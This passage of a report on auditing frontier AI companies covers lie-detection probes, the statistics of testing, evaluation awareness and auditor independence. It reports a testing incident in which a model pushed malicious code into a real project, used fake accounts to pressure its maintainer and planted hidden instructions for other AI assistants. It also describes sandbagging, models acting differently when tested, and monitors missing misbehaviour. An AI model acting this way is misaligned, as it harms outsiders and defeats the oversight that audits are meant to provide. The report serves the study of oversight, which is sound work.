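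To test lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a model was asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive. In one, Llama was told to give a wrong answer and replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of food. The probe was given the question and reply but not the instructions. It reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

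The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it was given only the text of the reply. So a rule that gave auditors just enough access for one model might give them too little for another.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by deliberately choosing a wrong answer. The probes scored 0.74 on Qwen but 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. On Llama and Mistral, probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse than those given only the text and word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the probes to recognise one particular kind of lie, or even traces of the instruction to deceive.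 This is a problem for safety audits because an auditor would want to catch a model that hides dangerous knowledge.

### How far do these results carry over?

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tests each took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters. The largest fairness probe had about 200,000, whereas auditors of frontier models have far less computing power than the company they are checking. The third test used much more realistic language models, but it covered only one audit question and relied on ready-made transcripts.

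Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers, which let them train the probes. A real auditor has no large collection of frontier models with their lies already labelled. But better methods might get more information from the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what auditors could achieve. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning, internal documents or interviews, and a legislator can't use them to determine how much access an auditor needs to judge catastrophic risk.

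They do suggest that the law should match access to the purpose of the audit. A company that won't reveal its model's internal workings could instead offer a fairness auditor thousands of extra queries, with little loss of rigour. Those queries would be almost no help to an auditor who suspects the company of sending false answers.

The timing of access matters too, and the experiments didn't vary it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that auditors who see only the finished model arrive too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Leading developers have since promised some outside evaluators access like an employee's,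 as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without most of its safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from training methods that cost millions of dollars to develop. Logs may contain users' private conversations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that an auditor who can study the safety classifiers will learn how to get past them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Even API access carries some risk, since outsiders have used it to extract training data and train imitations of a model.

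Companies may also have less respectable motives for refusing deeper access. Casper and colleagues point out that it could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage a company's reputation or get it sued. An auditor can't easily tell which motive is behind a refusal. The same difficulty arises with publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can reveal, citing trade secrets.

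Casper and colleagues argue that companies can allow thorough audits without handing over the weights. An auditor could develop its analysis on a mock version of the model, then run it against the real model on the developer's servers and receive only the results. Such a system needs careful design, because some results would reveal the weights. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*. In the Llama model from the lie-detection tests, *x* has 8,192 entries. An auditor who saw both *x* and *Wx* for 8,192 sufficiently varied examples could, in principle, calculate *W* exactly.

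Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies considering a merger let small, isolated teams examine each other's secrets. A company can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, and use contracts to make auditors liable for leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to hire them.

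The auditor also has to protect its test questions, which lose their value if the company sees them. A *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip, can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

All these protections take up the company's staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a second obstacle to wider access. Some disagreements will remain, and Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. Otherwise, in a three-week audit, a company could avoid granting a request by prolonging the dispute until the audit ends.

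## What can testing a model show about its safety?

Even if the company gives the auditor everything it asks for, the auditor can run only a limited number of tests. Customers will soon have used the model many more times than that.

### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests on a model that fails a share *p* of the time. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests in a 100-test audit.

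To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The model may fail much less often than that, or never, but these tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need 300 million tests without a failure, as many as three days of real use.

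How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate 30,000 rude replies a day, but not 30,000 working pieces of ransomware.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor rewords each of 100 questions 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%.

### When the tests don't match real use

The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. Suppose every test is a short question, but 1% of real use is long tasks the model carries out alone, and 1% of those go wrong. At 100 million uses a day, that is 10,000 failures a day, and testing a million more short questions wouldn't reveal any of them.

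A failure rate measured on random prompts doesn't predict how a model will fare against attackers, because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly. Red-teamers therefore search for failures on purpose, which is a better way to find them but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Anthropic gives this warning about audits in which it looks for interesting failures, and adds that a model may score well partly because the search missed the version of a scenario in which the model would have failed.

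### Why a failed hacking test proves little

Tests of dangerous abilities are limited in a different way because they establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a hacking task shows that the model is capable of it, but when a model fails, someone else may still get it to succeed with better prompts or tools, or with more computing power or time.

A test's result can also depend on how many attempts the auditor makes. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a version of Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower", one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks for hacking tests, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, and ten attempts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one success.

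Auditors can narrow the gap by giving the model better instructions, more software tools and a bigger budget. They can't close it, since attackers have months after the release to think of something the auditor didn't. A model may also deliberately do worse than it can, which is called *sandbagging*. An auditor who reports that a model failed at a task should therefore say how hard the testers tried, and a company that relies on the result should leave a margin for error.

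### How results expire

No model had solved Cooling Tower when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the same model, solved it when the institute tested it about a month after the launch. A report that the model couldn't complete the exercise would have been correct about the first snapshot but wrong about the later one, which had the same name.

A model's abilities can change even if its weights don't. A chatbot that can only describe a fraud becomes more dangerous when the developer connects it to email and a payment system. Safeguards can change too. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions in August, any earlier measurement of what the product refused went out of date, but tests of the model without classifiers still held. This is a practical reason for auditors to state the conditions behind each finding, as Brundage and colleagues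 propose. Auditors would then know which tests to repeat after an update, instead of repeating them all.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can behave differently in a test than it does in use if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described research in which models did far better than chance at working out what an evaluation was for. Some models' written reasoning mentioned clues such as a multiple-choice format or messages tidier than those real users tend to write.

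If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 10,000 clean results are evidence only of how it behaves in tests, and another million wouldn't change that. A model could behave this way without planning to deceive anyone, because training may have produced good habits that appear only in situations resembling a test.

How a test starts can also affect its result. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found none that did so unprompted. When it had models continue from a point where sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. The institute said models' growing awareness that they are being tested is a concern for this kind of work.

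### Does it matter who is asking?

Models can also pick up clues about who is testing them. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published a study of this, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The study kept the tasks the same and changed only the user.

The researchers compiled 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and invented members of the American public. They ran most of the tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address. They also added a short memory file with the user's name and job.

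Under each identity, they gave Claude about 100 items on each of four tasks where the user's name should make no difference. Claude had to say how it would act in a moral dilemma and how confident it was that it would really do so, estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question, grade an answer to someone else's question, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

Claude answered well-known people in AI slightly differently from members of the public. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard question. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. With invented employees of the same organisations, its confidence and grades shifted in the same direction, but by less.

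The shifts were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from her as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to do so with requests from the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked for special treatment, and think the effect is an accident of training.

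They then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the model's confidence in its own behaviour on 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant on 16. But when they repeated the full study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect. Because the names with the largest effect can differ between models, an auditor can't solve the problem by avoiding a short list of them.

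Reading the models' reasoning doesn't solve this problem either. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted.

The effects are small, and the study's design may make them look more general than they are. The researchers dropped several tasks that had shown no effect in a pilot study, most of which asked fairly objective questions. Three of four detailed marking schemes also removed the gap in grades, and outright refusals hardly changed on average. A test with a clear pass mark is probably less likely to be affected than one that relies on the model's judgement. But an auditor who logs in with a work address may be measuring how the model treats auditors, and repeating some tests from an ordinary customer's account would be an easy way to check.

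### The UK institute's incident

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

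In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No real-world harm followed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had called its targets "personas", and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers still didn't know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

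To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from partway through. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work in writing and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the live internet. In some runs they let the model continue while a simulator generated the internet's responses. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

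With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it continued the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Of the seven models tested this way, all but Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking a model what it would do.

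When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to Claude, though plenty of human programmers have such a file in their projects. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it was 2026. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued favoured continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 gave more of them as the attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. This is a hypothesis, because they had no access to the training details.

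They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles were its main reason for stopping |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated |
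| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of room for text in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | More awareness of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | More awareness of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | More awareness of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles were its main reason for stopping |

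The zero results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 don't rule out attacks by either model. With no attacks in 300 runs, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on Opus 5.5's attack rate at 1%. But the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times, and if repeats tended to give the same result, the bound is closer to 3%. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that an attack would be too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is better read as a minimum, since longer runs would have given it more time to attack.

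The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The institute's researchers don't rule out better training, but say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to it. That seems right, because the newer models would get the same results if they had only become better at spotting tests.

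Tests of GPT-6 Astra may be biased in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake might attack targets it would leave alone in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 had, after all, called real people simulated, and OpenAI has reported that a model expressed a similar belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

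### What auditors can do about it

Testers can inspect the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. The methods aren't dependable yet. Goyal and colleagues found that giving a lie detector access to more of a model's internals doesn't always help it detect kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. Another technique trains one model to translate a second model's internal activity into plain language. The translating model is rewarded when a third model can reconstruct the activity from its description, but the description may still be false.

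Auditors can also make tests more realistic by using untidy requests, working tools and the names of real people, but too much realism can be dangerous. In the July incident, a live internet connection made the exercise realistic but also exposed a stranger to an attack, and the institute no longer provides one as standard. Simulations avoid that danger, but a model may recognise that they aren't real. Replays edit the record of what the model has already done, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such methods could lose their validity if models can recognise the edits and act on them.

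Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to go outside the test environment and "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking", Krywko reports. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by sampling random interactions, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

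A sample of real use reflects the requests people actually make, and it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But an auditor can find a harmful answer only after somebody has received it, and rare failures are still hard to find. If one interaction in a million is harmful, a model with 100 million uses a day produces 100 harmful ones, yet an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Chiodo's method seems better for checking whether a test result holds up in practice, and Steinhardt's objection is a good reason to keep testing before release.

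A gradual release has some of the benefits of both testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that a 24-hour review before wider use inside Anthropic missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The problems reached Anthropic's staff but not the public. The think tank wants to keep tests before release but rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

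Software can review far more transcripts than a human auditor can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

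Even a complete search can miss misbehaviour if the reviewer doesn't recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that ignored this reasoning and checked who owned the target might have done better.

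## How independent are auditors from the companies they audit?

Companies often hire their own auditors, which can discourage auditors from reporting the problems they find. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to give the company a favorable result.

Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year to examine the company with the cyberattack screen, and could expect to keep the client for five more years. The auditor discovers that engineers switch the screen off for business customers. If reporting this creates a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor an average of $2.5 million in fees. If there is a 20% chance that someone later exposes a false report, the penalty must exceed $12.5 million for honest reporting to be the better financial choice (0.2 × $12.5 million = $2.5 million).

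Few auditors would make this calculation, and most have a reputation to protect. But an auditor can also favor the company without lying, by sampling fewer logs, accepting an engineer's explanation or calling the gap minor. Evaluators who refuse payment face a similar problem, because a company that dislikes their report can deny them access in the future.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from a two-year randomised experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could order the plant to close.

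The researchers took 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

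The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Engineers repeated some measurements there too, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better auditors. The plants then cut their average emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other group. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate readings reaching the regulator.

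The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. A law that copied only the flat fee might achieve very little.

The same problem probably affects any AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, but Gujarat's solution is harder to copy. A second engineer can check a reading by sampling the same chimney, and a second AI auditor can recount how many of 500 malicious requests the screen blocks. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and auditors who could easily replace one another, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a new evaluator might need months to learn how one of them works. Finally, the plants faced numerical limits and a regulator that could shut them down. More honest reports would presumably have reduced pollution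 much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

### Enron's auditor

Financial auditors had licences and professional rules long before AI auditors existed, but these weren't enough at Enron. The American energy company went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accountancy firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 it had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. A serious dispute with Enron could have put all of that income at risk. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

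Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had collapsed. Andersen had risked its reputation for one client, which defenders of private auditing often argue auditors won't do. It probably did so because the people who handled Enron had more to lose from an angry client than from a scandal that might never come.

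Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the decision instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over after five years. If a company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for an audit firm within the past year, that firm can't audit the company. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards, inspects audit firms and punishes bad work. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board.

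The board's inspectors judged that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the typical one is probably better, and a weak audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, that is a high rate for a profession that has been closely supervised for two decades. Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way, so their equivalent rate is unknown.

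### Evaluators move in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied within a week with a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for the same access as an internal assessor, direct contact with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also asked each lab to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities. METR belongs to the forum, so the letter is partly a supplier stating its own terms, although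 they would protect its competitors just as well.

The agreements that followed differ a good deal. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of employee-like access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The table compares four of the arrangements.

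| Arrangement | Size or length | What the evaluator examines | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management, with access like that of internal risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Five-year plan | The newest models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic says it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators |
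| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays |

OpenAI's terms also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how disputes are settled. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

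Apollo, one of the evaluators, soon complained too. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. It had kept the right to describe such limits publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

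Of the four arrangements, Accenture's looks most like Andersen's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An Accenture team that found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product its employer depends on. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from pooled or government funds, and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

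### Bargaining over what to publish

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies were privately asking for more control than that. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Watching evaluators would protect secrets, but engineers probably won't tell them awkward information in front of a colleague.

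According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, and that only new evaluators need its approval for their reports, while they learn how its models work. It is strange to apply the stricter rule to new evaluators, because they have the least standing to resist edits. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

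Some redactions are reasonable, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that the secrets a lab considers crucial can overlap with the evidence about a model's risk.

METR was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

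Redaction categories that look narrow in a contract can evidently cover most of the evidence when the subject is how fast a company's research is moving. An assessment of a prompt filter would probably lose much less. Krywko reports that Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The promise is useful, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see what was redacted. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

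### Does working inside make auditors too friendly?

Edwards also called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She means that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do, even without a bribe. Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

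This worry has precedents. Andersen's auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Those examiners have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

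Even so, those examiners had a protection that METR lacks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges overstates the case by calling the comparison "a malicious lie", but the difference is real, because a bank can't end its own supervision.

The argument for auditors working inside companies is that outsiders miss too much, including the problems early in development that worry Apollo Research. Although Chiodo worries about Friday drinks, he also says that auditors need "access to people, primarily", and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Without access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not have told anyone that important evidence about the pace of research existed but was secret.

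METR hasn't behaved like a captured evaluator so far. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But METR's team has been inside Anthropic for less than two months, whereas Andersen audited Enron for about 16 years. Capture probably builds slowly and affects an auditor's judgements more than the facts it reports. An embedded auditor is unlikely to hide that a screen was off, but might gradually come to agree that the lapse didn't matter much.

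On balance, embedding evaluators in a lab seems worth the risk, because a fully independent evaluator who sees only the model's answers can't uncover much. Evaluators could also reduce the risk by replacing embedded staff every year or two and having colleagues who have never worked at the lab review the conclusions.

### Few auditors, and many friends

Evaluators can have close social and professional ties to the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges). It also works from a research centre that hosts some lab employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit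 foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation had ended.

Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to assess frontier models. Both points are fair. A rule against auditors with a friend or former colleague at a lab might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

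The complaint about METR's funding is weaker. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. The charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders hold Anthropic shares, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that the charity always meant the money for METR but admits he can't prove it. Even if he is right, a donor's investments put less pressure on an evaluator than a contract the company can cancel.

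METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and many of them don't evaluate models. If five developers each admitted two teams of six, in keeping with the forum's request for different perspectives, that would take 60 people, not counting compliance audits. Chiodo goes further and wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because he thinks a team can't audit a job that none of its members understand.

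Stricter independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. If auditors can't work at two labs at once, or have to wait a year after leaving one, each developer needs its own team and fewer people qualify to join that team. Lawmakers could phase such rules in, starting with the most senior auditors, whose judgement matters most.

### Which remedies would work?

Assigning auditors at random would do the most to change their incentives. In the example at the start of this section, an honest report would no longer cost the auditor $2.5 million if the company couldn't choose next year's auditor, and even a modest penalty for a false report would then make honesty more profitable. A pure lottery isn't practical yet because there are so few evaluators. Instead, a public body could keep a list of qualified teams and draw one for each developer every three years, which would give the team time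 to learn the company's systems.

Pooled funding is easier to arrange. If five developers each paid $10 million a year into a common fund, it could pay for 50 audits at $1 million each. But even if developers no longer paid their evaluators directly, they could still choose them, limit their access and redact their reports. Anthropic has set itself a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

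Rechecks work well for anything an evaluator can count. For example, a second team could rerun a random tenth of the first team's tests without warning. For matters of judgement, the nearest substitute is to publish the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this lets other scientists work out which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they wouldn't have to trust them on hard scientific questions. METR didn't fully meet this standard in that investigation because it withheld its prompts and code. Redactions as heavy as those in its Anthropic assessment also defeat much of the purpose of publishing evidence.

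A standards board like the one Congress created after Enron could run all of this, but it would start with far fewer established methods. Accountants had agreed on how to measure profit long before 2002, but Cotra points out that nobody has settled on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The board could begin by regulating conduct through cooling-off periods, inspections of auditors' working papers and a neutral person to rule on disputed redactions.

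AI regulation could also borrow a rule from American securities law. When a listed company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor over the accounts. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could still drop an evaluator after a bad report, but it would have to announce the change publicly.

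## What have outside reviews of leading AI companies found?

In 2026 METR published three reviews based on much more than tests of a finished model. One investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The other two examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and whether Anthropic had described the speed-up accurately.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

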